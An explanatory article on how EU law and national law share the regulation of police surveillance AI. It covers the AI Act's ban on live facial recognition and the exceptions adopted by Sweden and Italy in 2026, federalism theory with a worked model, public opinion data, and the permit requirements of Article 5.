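# Common EU Rules and National Variation in Governing Surveillance AI

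## Who decides on police surveillance in the European Union

In 2026 Sweden and Italy each gave their police legal authority to use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people walking past a camera with those of people the police are looking for. Both acted under the European Union's AI Act of 2024 but set different conditions. In Sweden the police may look for a crime suspect this way only if the offence can bring four years or more in prison, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, a notice from the Swedish parliament. The Italian decree also covers recorded images. It allows visitors' face images to be linked to the identity details on their tickets at certain places and events where public order is a concern. The data stay on file for seven days, and police may run facial recognition on them after a crime, according to Studio Cataldi's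 *IA*, a summary on an Italian legal news site.

Surveillance AI is any AI used to identify, track, profile or flag people. Facial recognition is the best-known kind, but police forces also use software that searches their own databases for links and patterns, and EU legislators have argued for years over the automated scanning of private messages. The EU sets common rules for much of this technology, but policing remains largely a national task, and in some countries a regional one. In Germany, for example, the 16 states (Länder) write most police law. People disagree about whether uniform rules or separate national ones better limit the risks of surveillance.

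Sweden and Italy illustrate how several bodies share decisions on police surveillance. EU legislators banned police from using live facial recognition in public places but let each state write exceptions into its own law. In Sweden, the government drafted a bill and parliament voted on it. In Italy, parliament delegated the drafting to the government through a law of September 2025 and received the draft for an opinion on 24 June 2026 (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026, cover page). The police and whoever signs the permit then choose the street, camera and day. In August, *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (Gräsberg, 2026) relayed a local radio report that police would be using the technology in Malmö by the autumn.

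### How the EU makes and enforces a law

Three institutions make most EU laws. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose them. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament can then amend the proposal, and both must approve it. National governments can therefore shape a surveillance rule twice, first in the Council and again when they apply it at home. The second chance matters most to governments outvoted by a qualified majority in the Council, because they must still follow the rule.

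Once a law is in force, the Commission enforces it. It can open a case against a state that breaks EU law and eventually take that state to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which can impose fines. It often starts with informal pressure. *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, while Italy's decree was still a draft, the EU publicly warned Italy that using AI to monitor citizens would breach the AI Act. Days later the Italian government approved the decree with extra safeguards. *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (Sky TG24, 2026) connects the changes to a Commission spokesperson's remarks, though the coalition parties had also been arguing over the text. A spokesperson's remarks have no legal force, so the episode is evidence of political pressure rather than enforcement.

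The two main forms of EU law are regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so companies, police officers and judges can rely on it without a national statute. A directive sets a result and a deadline, and each state writes its own law to achieve that result. The AI Act is a regulation. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED) of 2016, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice authorities, is a directive, so each country has its own version. Countries can also be late in implementing directives. They had until May 2018 to write the LED into national law, but Spain had not done so by February 2021, when the Court of Justice ordered it to pay €15 million, plus a further penalty for each day of delay.

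*Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, the Riksdag justice committee's report on the Swedish bill, describes the ban on police use of live facial recognition as the main rule, to which a state may legislate exceptions if it builds in legal safeguards and controls. The ban thus applies directly, as a regulation should, but the exceptions work more like a directive that no state has to carry out.

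### Powers that the EU shares with its states

The EU may act only where its member states have given it a power in one of two treaties, the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It shares most of the powers that bear on surveillance with its member states. In a shared field, the states may legislate until the EU does. After that, EU law takes precedence over national law on the matters it covers.

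Article 114 TFEU lets the EU replace differing national rules where the differences hinder trade in the internal market, the EU's area of free trade among its members. Facial recognition software is a product that companies sell across borders, so the EU can regulate how developers build, test and document it, even when their only customers are police forces. These market rules also determine what police forces can buy, which gives critics of EU involvement in policing grounds to object.

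Article 16 TFEU lets the EU regulate how national authorities handle personal data when they act within the scope of EU law. It is the legal basis for the LED and for the part of the AI Act that restricts live facial recognition by police, while Article 114 is the basis for most of the rest of the Act. Because Ireland and Denmark negotiated special positions on justice and policing when they agreed to the treaties, the restriction on live facial recognition does not bind Denmark, and it binds Ireland only so far as Ireland has joined the related rules on police cooperation.

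Articles 87 to 89 TFEU give the EU a separate power over police cooperation, which it uses mainly to share information between national forces. For example, a 2024 regulation known as Prüm II provides for automated searches of facial images across national police databases. The EU does not run a police force with powers of arrest. Its police agency, Europol, supports national forces but may not use coercion, and Article 72 TFEU leaves responsibility for law and order and internal security with the member states.

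Article 4(2) TEU requires the EU to respect the states' role in keeping law and order, but only national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU therefore has some authority over policing. The AI Act leaves out systems that states use exclusively for national security. The Swedish statute likewise covers the Security Service only in the limited situations where it fights crime unconnected with national security, according to Justitieutskottet.

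Because the boundary of EU law depends on a measure's purpose, governments have a reason to classify as much surveillance as they can as national security. The Court of Justice limited this in 2020, in a case about the transfer of bulk communications data to British intelligence agencies. It held that a state does not escape EU law merely because it adopted a measure to protect national security. EU law still covers the duties that a state places on telephone companies, though the agencies' own activities may be exempt.

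### Which level should act, and how far

Even where the EU shares a power with its member states, it must meet two further conditions in Article 5 TEU before using it. National politicians invoke both when they object to a proposal.

Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU acts outside its exclusive powers only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. A system for exchanging data on wanted people across borders easily meets this test because no state can build it alone, but an EU rule on which lamp posts a town may fit with cameras would be hard to justify. National parliaments have eight weeks to check each proposal against this principle. A chamber that finds a breach sends a reasoned opinion, and if enough chambers do so, the Commission must review its proposal. Chambers may also send other comments, known as political dialogue contributions, which do not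 count towards triggering a review.

The subsidiarity test concerns which level of government should make a decision, not whether the decision is a good one. Many of the arguments politicians make in its name go further. A parliament may believe that scanning everyone's private messages is wrong whoever orders it. That is a serious objection, but it rests on fundamental rights, and a reasoned opinion is poorly suited to raising it.

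The second condition is proportionality, which means that EU action may go no further than its aim requires. If a duty to log every face search is enough to expose misuse, the EU should not also prescribe how each police station staffs its control room. This treaty rule protects member states from EU overreach. Courts and legislators also apply a separate proportionality test, from rights law, to protect people from excessive police surveillance. Swedish police, for example, may use live facial recognition only if the reasons for it outweigh the intrusion.

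Where the EU does act, it usually harmonises, which means that it replaces differing national rules with a common one. It can do this more or less tightly:

- Minimum harmonisation sets a common level of protection that states may exceed but not undercut. The LED works this way, so a state may protect people in police files more strictly than the directive requires.
- Full harmonisation sets a rule from which states may depart in neither direction. A state may not, for example, demand a second national certificate for a facial recognition system that has already passed the AI Act's checks.
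- A national option is a clause that lets each state decide whether or how to use a power. The AI Act contains one on whether police may use live facial recognition at all.

The AI Act combines common rules with national options, so it makes little sense to call the whole law either uniform or flexible. The effect of an option also depends on the default. For live facial recognition, the default is a ban, which stays in place unless a government acts. National governments can therefore only allow more surveillance than the common rule does. If the default were permission, states would use the option to restrict their police.

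### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition starts with software that finds a face in a camera image. A second program turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. According to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), an Italian news report on a facial recognition decree, the numbers vary with features such as the distance between the eyes, the shape of the jaw and the position of the cheekbones. This is roughly right, but in current systems nobody picks the features by hand. Developers train a neural network on many photographs until it produces similar numbers for pictures of the same person and dissimilar numbers for pictures of different people.

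The software then compares the template with stored templates. In a live search, these come from a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Each comparison gives a score for how alike two faces are. According to Il Post, the system calculates a resemblance rather than recognising anybody, and people decide what to do about it. The origin of the stored pictures is a separate legal question. The Italian decree forbids building biometric databases through untargeted mass collection from the web, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

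Someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. Two photographs of the same man can score poorly because he has aged, turned his head or stepped into shadow, and two strangers can score well because they look alike. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers, called false matches. Raising it does the reverse. A better algorithm or a sharper camera reduces both kinds of error, but with the same equipment, changing the threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

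The expected number of false alerts is roughly the number of passers-by, multiplied by the number of people on the watchlist, multiplied by the chance that any one comparison produces a false match. In the example below, 100,000 people cross a station concourse in a day, and ten of them are on the watchlist. The figures are invented and assume that the system checks each person once.

| Threshold | People on the watchlist | Chance of a false match per comparison | False alerts | Wanted people found | Share of alerts that are right |
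|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 100 | 9 of 10 | about 8% |
| Higher | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 10 | 7 of 10 | about 41% |
| Lower | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1,000 | 9 of 10 | about 1% |

In the first row, most alerts are wrong even at an error rate of one in a million, because almost nobody in the station is on the watchlist. In the third row, a watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts from the same crowd and software, so a legislator who widens the list of crimes that justify a search also increases the number of innocent people whom officers stop. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested a large number of algorithms and found that many produced false matches far more often for some ethnic groups than for others, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. The AI Act does not prescribe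 a threshold. In practice, the supplier proposes one and the police force adjusts it.

Lawyers treat all this as a form of remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. A passport gate does not count, because the traveller steps up to it and the machine checks one face against one document. Real-time RBI identifies people as they are filmed or after a short delay, so police cannot avoid the AI Act's rules by waiting a minute. Post RBI identifies people later, from stored images. An officer running a later search often receives a ranked list of candidates, which the system may fill even when the person in the picture is not in the database. An investigator settling on the closest match is then a greater danger than a flood of alerts.

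People disagree about how intrusive live facial recognition is. The Swedish government argued, in the bill that Justitieutskottet summarises, that the technology collects no new information because the software only processes footage from existing cameras, doing in seconds what might take people days or weeks. The point about speed is sound, but it weakens the argument, because most passers-by stay anonymous when nobody has time to watch the footage, and software that turns every face into a template removes that protection. The government accepted that using the technology in public places restricts the rights of a potentially large number of people, and gave this as a reason to use it no more than necessary.

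### A yardstick for containing surveillance risk

Comparing uniform rules with national ones requires a measure that does not favour either in advance. The measure used here is how well rules contain surveillance risk, which means making intrusive uses fewer and narrower, reducing errors, and stopping and remedying abuse faster. Each of these can be assessed in any law and, where records exist, in police practice.

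The range of uses covers how often the police use a tool, where they use it, and on how many people. The number of faces scanned is a better guide to this range than the number of permits, because one permit for a busy station can cover more people than fifty permits for a side street.

Purposes are the reasons for which the law allows police surveillance. A short list of purposes can still be broad. "Finding a kidnapped person" limits the police tightly, while "needs of public order" could cover any football match or demonstration. Lists also tend to change, so the date of a comparison matters.

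Errors include false and missed matches and their consequences. If an officer checks a false match against the photograph and lets the person go, the harm is small. An arrest based on a false match is more serious, and a law requiring a human check before any action can do more to prevent it than a better algorithm.

Remedy covers who outside the police can stop an unlawful use, how quickly, and whether the people affected find out and can have their data deleted or get compensation. The wording of a law is a weak guide to how well this works in practice. Swedish police may start an urgent search without a permit if they apply for one within 24 hours, and Il Post reported the same limit for the Italian decree when the government approved it. The deadline protects people only if prosecutors and judges sometimes refuse permission, and the law's text cannot show whether they do.

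A state can do well on one of these four measures and badly on another. It may permit very few purposes but have a data protection authority too small to inspect anything, or permit many purposes but keep excellent records. A single score would hide these differences. The measures also cover only how well a law limits and oversees surveillance, not how much it helps the police. A total ban does well on all four, but it stops police from using the technology to find kidnapped children. A reader who cares most about crime will rank the same laws differently.

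National resistance to common rules can move a country either way on this measure. Some governments and parliaments want more freedom to surveil than the EU allows. They press for wider exceptions in the Council or draft national laws close to the limit, as the Commission evidently believed Italy had done in July 2026. Others refuse surveillance that a common rule would impose, such as a duty on messaging services to scan private messages for images of child abuse. A complaint that Brussels is meddling in national affairs may therefore come from a minister who wants more cameras or from a parliament that wants fewer. Parties within a country also disagree. In the Swedish Riksdag, the Centre Party moved to reject the facial recognition bill, while the Left and the Greens sought a time limit and an evaluation. The justice committee advised against all of these motions, and the bill passed.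 Those parties were resisting their own government, since the AI Act had left Sweden free to keep the ban.

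## What theory predicts about common rules and national variation

Economists who study federal systems have argued since the 1950s about which level of government should make which decisions. They were thinking of parks, schools and air pollution, but much of their reasoning also applies to surveillance AI. Constitutional writers offer older arguments about tyranny and faction. Each argument depends on premises that may be true of one kind of surveillance AI but not another.

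### Arguments for a common rule

The main economic argument for central rules is that one jurisdiction's choices can have spillovers, or effects on people elsewhere. Wallace Oates, in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (2001), sorted pollution into three cases. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so a central authority has to set the limit. Bad drinking water harms only the town that supplies it, so the town can decide. Most pollution falls in between. Smoke, for example, dirties the air at home and then drifts over a border.

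The effects of surveillance AI similarly range from local to cross-border. A camera over a market square mostly films people who live nearby, but its effects reach further once police share the images, as Prüm II lets them do. Europol also holds large amounts of data from police forces, companies and the web and is upgrading its facial recognition, according to the civil liberties group Statewatch's *Automating Authority* (2025). A wrongly labelled face in one country's files can therefore lead to a false match in another. Message scanning comes closest to the carbon dioxide case, because a state that orders it also exposes the messages of everyone abroad who writes to its residents.

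Spillovers justify central action, but not necessarily a uniform standard. Oates points out that the efficient level of pollution control usually differs from place to place. Neighbouring states can also sometimes resolve spillovers without central action. Two states that harm each other can agree to mutual limits, but a state downstream of a polluter has little to offer except money.

A second argument is the race to the bottom. The phrase adapts one that the American law professor William Cary used in 1974, when he accused Delaware of attracting companies with lax corporate law. The argument assumes that governments compete for something mobile, that strict rules drive it away, and that each government ignores the losses it causes elsewhere. According to Oates, economic models show that competition between many small jurisdictions with a full range of taxes can lead to efficient choices,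 but that standards tend to be too lax when governments can tax only mobile capital or try to outmanoeuvre their neighbours.

Police surveillance does not fit these premises well. Few companies choose a country for its facial recognition law, except perhaps suppliers looking for a test site. Crime is a more plausible mobile factor. If cameras in one city push pickpockets into the next, the second city has a reason to install cameras too, and both may end up with more surveillance than either wanted.

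Oates reasoned that if such a race occurred in pollution policy, conditions would worsen until the central government stepped in, and no state would then go beyond the central standard. American evidence mostly contradicts both predictions. Particulate emissions had been falling since the late 1940s, long before the federal air quality standards that followed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, and some states regulated pesticides more strictly than federal law required. One study that Oates reviews found that states spent more on pollution control when their neighbours had strict rules but did not respond to lax neighbours. This is weaker evidence about surveillance, because air pollution affects everyone, including voters, while the people whom police watch most closely may be few and unpopular.

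James Madison made a third argument in *Federalist No. 10* (1787). In a small republic, he wrote, people who share a passion or interest can easily form a majority and oppress the rest. A larger republic contains more factions, which makes such a majority less likely. By this reasoning, EU legislators can protect people from their own national government if most legislators do not share that government's aims and somebody can enforce the common rule against it. Critics of Hungary's 2025 law allowing facial recognition against people at banned assemblies make this kind of argument.

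The remaining argument for common rules is that they lower suppliers' costs. A company that sells facial recognition software spends much the same on documenting and testing a system whether it has one customer or a hundred. If it needed separate approval in each of 27 countries, it would pay much of that cost 27 times, and small firms might stop selling. That is a good reason for a common product standard, but it has little to do with containing surveillance risk. Cheaper approval makes surveillance tools cheaper, so police forces may buy more of them. A common standard reduces risk only if it is stricter, or better enforced, than the national standards it replaces.

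### Arguments for letting states differ

The decentralisation theorem in Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) applies to a public service that affects only the place providing it and that a central government could not provide more cheaply. Letting each place choose the level that suits its residents is then at least as good as setting any single level for everyone, and better if people in different places want different things. Musgrave's *Economics of Fiscal Federalism* (1971) makes the same point with street lighting and fire services, which one town may want more of than another. If Swedes wanted facial recognition at railway stations and Austrians did not, a single rule would go against the wishes of one of them.

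The theorem's weakest premise is that a central government must set the same rules everywhere. A legislature that knew what each region wanted could write different rules for each, and a common law can leave some choices to member states, as the AI Act does. The argument for national choice therefore depends on whether national politicians know better than EU legislators what their voters want, and are more willing to act on it.

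Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people also reveal their wishes by moving to places whose services suit them. The evidence is mixed. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe one study in which American communities grew more alike over time, although such moves should have made them more different, and another in which people moved towards places with falling pollution. Few Europeans are likely to change country, language and job over facial recognition, so they have to reveal their wishes about it mainly by voting.

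Lawmakers can also learn from national variation. In a 1932 dissent, the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory, trying out policies without risk to the rest of the country. Economists call this laboratory federalism, and *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 1999) lists it among the field's active research topics. It works only if states try different things, record the results in comparable form and pay attention to one another. In police surveillance, the records are likely to be the problem. If one force counts alerts and another counts arrests, lawmakers can learn very little from comparing 27 different laws, so this argument for national powers also supports common record-keeping. Politicians may also prefer to wait, because one who can copy a neighbour's success has little reason to risk going first, as the American law and economics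 scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1980.

Separate laws may also limit the damage from a mistake. Madison made this point too, in the same essay, when he wrote that factional leaders might inflame their own state without setting fire to the others. If any legislature has a one in ten chance of writing a bad surveillance law, and the 27 member states are equal in size, the expected number of people living under a bad law is the same whether the EU writes one law or each state writes its own. But a single law puts everybody under a bad rule one time in ten, while 27 separate laws usually include two or three bad ones and many better ones for comparison. Having separate laws helps if the comparison leads to faster repair, but not if states copy one another's mistakes or EU legislators make fewer mistakes.

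The last argument is that a divided system has more points at which someone can refuse surveillance. In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), Madison described two levels of government as a double security for people's rights because each would check the other. Live facial recognition in the EU works roughly this way, since EU legislators, a national parliament and whoever authorises its use can each refuse it.

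As with national options, however, the effect of points of refusal depends heavily on the default. They limit surveillance when the default is a ban, but they delay restrictions on tools that police already use. If a common rule orders surveillance, a national refusal breaches EU law, so parliaments that oppose message scanning fight the proposal before it passes.

### A worked example

A small model shows how spillovers and differing preferences pull against each other. Two states each choose a level of surveillance, where 0 means none. The strict state prefers level 2 and the permissive state prefers level 6. Each loses the squared distance between its actual level and its preferred level, plus *k* times the other state's level:

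loss = (own level − preferred level)² + *k* × (other state's level)

The number *k* measures how much one state's surveillance harms the other. Without a common rule, the states choose 2 and 6 whatever *k* is, because neither considers the harm it does to the other. The table gives their combined loss under four arrangements, each with the best level or limit that legislators could pick. Under an upper limit, the strict state stays at 2 and the permissive state goes up to the limit.

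| Arrangement | Levels at *k* = 2 | Combined loss at *k* = 2 | Levels at *k* = 6 | Combined loss at *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state chooses | 2 and 6 | 16 | 2 and 6 | 48 |
| One level for both | 3 and 3 | 22 | 1 and 1 | 38 |
| Common upper limit, with freedom to be stricter | 2 and 5 | 15 | 2 and 3 | 39 |
| A different limit for each state | 1 and 5 | 14 | 0 and 3 | 31 |

At *k* = 2, the two states lose a total of 16 when they choose separately. The strict state loses 2 × 6 = 12 from its neighbour's surveillance, and the permissive state loses 2 × 2 = 4. An upper limit of 5 reduces the total to 15, because the permissive state loses 1 by lowering its level and its neighbour loses 2 less. A single level of 3 is the worst of the three options, with a total loss of 22. It reduces the spillovers to 12, but the states lose another 10 by moving away from the levels they prefer.

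At *k* = 6, each level of surveillance does three times as much harm abroad, so even the strict state's level of 2 does 12 in harm to its neighbour. An upper limit of 3 doesn't reduce this harm, because the strict state has no reason of its own to go below 2. A single level of 1 lowers surveillance in both states. Compared with the limit of 3, it reduces spillover harm by 18 and adds 17 in losses from unmet preferences, so it is better by one. The single level is better than separate choices once *k* passes 4, and better than an upper limit that leaves the strict state free once *k* passes about 5.7. Agrawal and colleagues describe a more general model with a similar result, in which central provision becomes better than decentralisation when spillovers are strong enough.

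The upper limit's poor result at *k* = 6 depends on where legislators set it. If they set it at 1, both states would want more but stop at 1, which matches the single level exactly. In this model, a well-chosen upper limit therefore never does worse than a single level. *Tobin Meets Oates*, a paper on the economics of federal systems, reaches a related conclusion about public services. When people care about what others elsewhere receive, a common minimum that local governments may exceed beats the other systems for a range of preferences. This applies to upper limits on surveillance because a limit on intrusion sets a minimum of protection.

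These results assume that surveillance harms the neighbour. If it mainly helped, say by catching criminals who cross the border, *k* would be negative and the best common rule would be a minimum amount of surveillance. At *k* = −2, the best minimum would be 3, and the strict state would have to surveil more than it wanted to.

The combined loss also does not show how losses are divided between the states. At *k* = 6, moving from separate choices to a single level of 1 cuts the strict state's loss from 36 to 7 but raises the permissive state's from 12 to 31. The permissive state's government would vote against the rule and, if outvoted, would have strong reason to apply it loosely. That government wants more freedom to surveil, whereas a state resisting a compulsory minimum wants less.

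### When governments do not choose what citizens want

The model assumes that each government's choice reflects its citizens' preferences. That is a reasonable simplification for street lighting, but it fails when a government uses surveillance to track journalists, opposition politicians or a minority, because the people harmed are the ones the government is trying to weaken.

Suppose that citizens of the permissive state also prefer level 2, but their government chooses 6 to watch its opponents. At *k* = 2, the loss from separate choices is then 32 instead of 16. An upper limit of 5, the best one given the government's stated preference, still leaves a loss of 23. If legislators knew what citizens wanted, they would set the limit at 1 and the loss would fall to 6. They can't easily find out, because the government's minister speaks for the country in the Council. The common rule protects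 people best when somebody other than the governments, such as the European Parliament or a court, helps set the limit.

Democratic governments can also neglect people who are outnumbered. Kieslich and Lünich (2024), in *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, surveyed 983 German citizens in June and July 2023. The respondents came from a volunteer panel and do not represent the whole population. Each read about one of four uses of RBI, in which police used it either live or after the fact, and either to catch criminals or to secure public events. The researchers then asked whether the law should ban RBI, require independent audits or require police to list their systems in a public database.

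Neither the timing nor the purpose made a detectable difference to the answers, although the AI Act treats live and later searches very differently. People who thought that RBI would disadvantage certain groups were much more likely to support a ban, and people who trusted the police were less likely to. A national majority that trusts the police can therefore support a law that allows RBI even if the errors fall mainly on people who don't trust the police.

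### Whether preferences differ between countries

The decentralisation theorem gives a reason for national variation only if people in different countries want different things. In 2019, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked about 35,000 people which kinds of personal information, including "your facial image for identity purposes", they would give in order to use a service. FRA's *Your rights matter* (2020) reports that the results varied strongly between countries. *EU Citizens Reluctant to Share their Biometric Data with Public Authorities* (2020), a commentary on the early results, reports that 17% of people in the EU would provide a facial image to use services run by a public administration, compared with 65% in Cyprus, 33% in France and 9% in Germany, Poland and Romania. The commentary warns that "identification" could mean several things, so the answers may be weak evidence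 of attitudes to police searches.

Support for police use of AI follows a different national pattern. For IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), researchers asked 3,006 adults in nine EU countries and the UK whether "the police and the military should use AI to support their operations", giving facial recognition and biometric surveillance as examples. Three quarters said yes. Support ranged from 67.9% in France to 84.7% in Romania, with Poland at 84%. The countries where people were least willing to share their own facial image in 2019 were thus among the most supportive of police and military use, while the reverse was true of France. Davies (2024) overstates this result in the headline of *Europeans don't trust AI when it comes to elections*, which says that Europeans trust AI for facial recognition. The question combined the police with the military and named facial recognition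 only as an example.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, commissioned a poll to test opinion on the national security exemption in the draft AI Act. *Public opinion polling among EU citizens* (2022) covers 6,105 adults in 12 member states, about 500 in each. Overall, 49% were uncomfortable with facial recognition in public places, with Poland at 74% and Belgium at 42%. By contrast, 84% of Poles backed police and military AI in 2024. Polish opinion may have changed, but the difference in the questions is a more likely explanation. Joanna Goodey, FRA's head of research, told a panel in 2020 that people tend to accept facial recognition against terrorism but object when the question concerns their own data.

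In a 2019 online survey that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews, 38% of Germans accepted facial recognition, compared with 48% of people in the UK, then still an EU member. *Facial Recognition* (2020) reports on a survey in the same countries, in which 44% of people in the UK supported government surveillance and 24% opposed it, while in Germany 34% supported it and 40% opposed it.

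Preferences differ between countries, but by less than the gap between 2 and 6 in the worked example might suggest. In IE University's poll, a clear majority in every country supported police and military use. With about 300 people per country, each national figure could be off by around five points, so the gap between France and Romania is probably real, but Germany's 75.6% and Sweden's 73.7% are too close to tell apart. The youngest and oldest respondents differed by nearly ten points, more than half the gap between the most and least supportive countries, and national rules cannot accommodate disagreements that exist within every country.

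People also care about the rules in other countries. In ECNL's poll, 65% said they would be concerned if they travelled to another EU country that gave them weaker protection when its secret services used AI. Even in Finland, the least worried country, 57% said so. This supports a common minimum of protection, but the national security exclusion largely removes secret services' use of AI from EU law.

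### Predictions that evidence can test

National laws can be similar because states copied one another, because their citizens want the same things, or because a common rule left them little room to differ. American states, for example, rarely set stricter air quality standards than the federal ones. This is consistent with a race to the bottom, but Oates thought it more likely that the federal standards were already so strict that no state wanted stricter ones. Timing can help separate these explanations, as can comparing the purposes a law permits with what the police do in practice.

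| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers | Errors and intrusions cross borders, mostly through shared databases and messaging services | Harm stays in the country whose police ran the search |
| Race to the bottom | States widen police powers soon after their neighbours do, and none stays stricter than the common rule requires | Some states keep stricter rules for years, or tighten them when a neighbour does |
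| Protection against an abusive government | EU rules stop a national law aimed at opponents or minorities while it still matters | The law stays in use during long EU proceedings |
| One market for vendors | Suppliers sell the same approved product in more countries, and more police forces buy it | Forces keep buying to separate national specifications |
| Differing preferences | National laws follow lasting differences in public opinion | Laws follow whichever party governs, while opinion is similar |
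| Learning from experiments | States publish comparable results, and later laws draw on them | Powers spread before anybody evaluates them |
| Containing mistakes | A faulty law stays in one state, which repairs it faster than the EU repairs its own | Several states copy the fault, or leave it in place |
| Points of refusal | States where more bodies must consent permit fewer uses, and those bodies sometimes refuse | Approval is routine, or police rely on urgent procedures to avoid it |

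## What the AI Act fixes for every state and what it leaves open

Of the arrangements in the worked example, the EU's rule on live facial recognition is closest to a common upper limit that leaves each state free to be stricter. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets this limit in Article 5. Article 26(10) sets a much looser limit on searches of recorded images, and the Act sets no limit on AI that a state uses only for national security. A government that wants more surveillance therefore has a reason to fit its searches into the looser categories, while a parliament that wants less needs to know how much stricter than the Act its own law can be.

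### What counts as a banned search

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of real-time RBI systems in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Mishcon de Reya's *Prohibited AI practices*, a law firm's online copy of Article 5, has the full wording. A search breaches the ban only if every one of these elements is present:

- Somebody uses the system. Companies may still develop live facial recognition and sell it to police forces, because this ban, unlike the others in Article 5, does not cover sales.
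- The system performs RBI, for which voice and gait count as well as faces.
- It does so without significant delay.
- The place is open to an undetermined number of people. Shops, stadiums, trains and ticketed concerts qualify, whoever owns them, but prisons, border control points and websites do not.
- The purpose is law enforcement, which means that the police, or somebody acting for them, are trying to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute crime or to protect public security.

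If one element is missing, the system is usually still "high-risk", which means the Act does not ban it but requires testing, records and human oversight.

In recital 17, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, legislators ruled out minor delays but did not say how long a significant delay is. A sensible test is whether the person has probably left the place by the time the search runs, because officers can then no longer act on the spot.

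Whether a search counts as law enforcement depends partly on national law. Some states treat looking for a missing person as an administrative task rather than a criminal inquiry. The Commission considers such searches to be outside Article 5, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The police then avoid that article's ban and permit system, but they still have to justify processing biometric data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law.

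The ban also does not cover ordinary identity checks. If an officer stops someone who cannot or will not give a name, the officer may run that person's face through a database without a permit under the Act, as long as EU or national law allows it.

Article 5 contains other bans that affect surveillance AI and give member states no comparable option. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the web or from CCTV. Police may not use AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime, though they may use it to support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime. The article also bans using biometric data to infer an individual's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation, but exempts some sorting of biometric data by police.

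### The three exceptions

Article 5(1)(h) allows police to use live RBI where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
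- finding or identifying somebody suspected or convicted of an offence on the list in Annex II, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the state concerned.

Some exceptions are narrower than others. Any missing person qualifies, whether or not police suspect a crime. A terrorist attack need only be foreseeable, whereas other threats to life must be imminent. Legislators accepted that a serious disruption of power or water supplies could be an imminent threat to life.

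Annex II lists 16 offences or groups of offences, among them terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. Legislators drew on the list of 32 offences for the European arrest warrant and left out about half, including fraud. A government can bring a minor form of environmental crime within the exception by raising its maximum sentence to four years, because the threshold applies to the maximum sentence in national law, but it cannot do the same for shoplifting, which is not on the list. National law also defines each offence, so the Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to diverge even between states that adopt the same exceptions.

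### What police need for a live search

Under Article 5(5), a national law that permits live RBI must name the purposes and offences it covers and set out how police apply for permits, who issues them and who supervises their use. A state may adopt any or none of the three exceptions and may set stricter conditions than the Act's. It may not add a fourth purpose or drop the permit requirement. The state must send its law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it, but does not need the Commission's approval.

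In practice, police also need a national law to give them a legal basis for processing biometric data in live RBI. The LED allows police to process biometric data on several grounds, but legislators made Article 5 a special rule that overrides those grounds for live RBI. They added in recital 38 that the Act is not itself meant to be the legal basis for processing the data.

Once a state has a law, each live search involves these steps:

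1. The police force assesses how its use of the system would affect fundamental rights. The assessment covers how long and how often the force will use the system, whom it will affect, and who will oversee it.
2. The force registers the system in an EU database. Police systems go into a section that the public cannot see. In urgent cases the force may register afterwards.
3. It applies to a judge or an independent administrative authority for a permit. It has to offer objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate, and the permit must keep the time, area and people involved to the strict minimum.
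4. If the police have no chance to obtain a permit first, they may start without one and apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
5. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and may not take a decision with adverse legal effects, such as an arrest, on the strength of the match alone.
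6. They notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act in that state, of each use.

The two authorities then report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes a yearly report on the whole EU. The national reports must include the number of permit decisions and their results, so outsiders should eventually be able to see whether judges ever refuse permits. Article 5 does not require the reports to include the number of faces the cameras scanned.

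States have some choice over who issues permits, but it is doubtful that prosecutors qualify. In a 2021 Estonian case, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve police access to phone records. That case concerned a different law, so it does not settle whether prosecutors can approve face searches, but a state that lets them do so risks a legal challenge.

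Article 14 requires two trained people to confirm a match separately before anybody acts on it. National law can waive this check for police where the state considers it disproportionate. Unlike the national option in Article 5(5), this one lets a state weaken a common protection against wrongful arrest.

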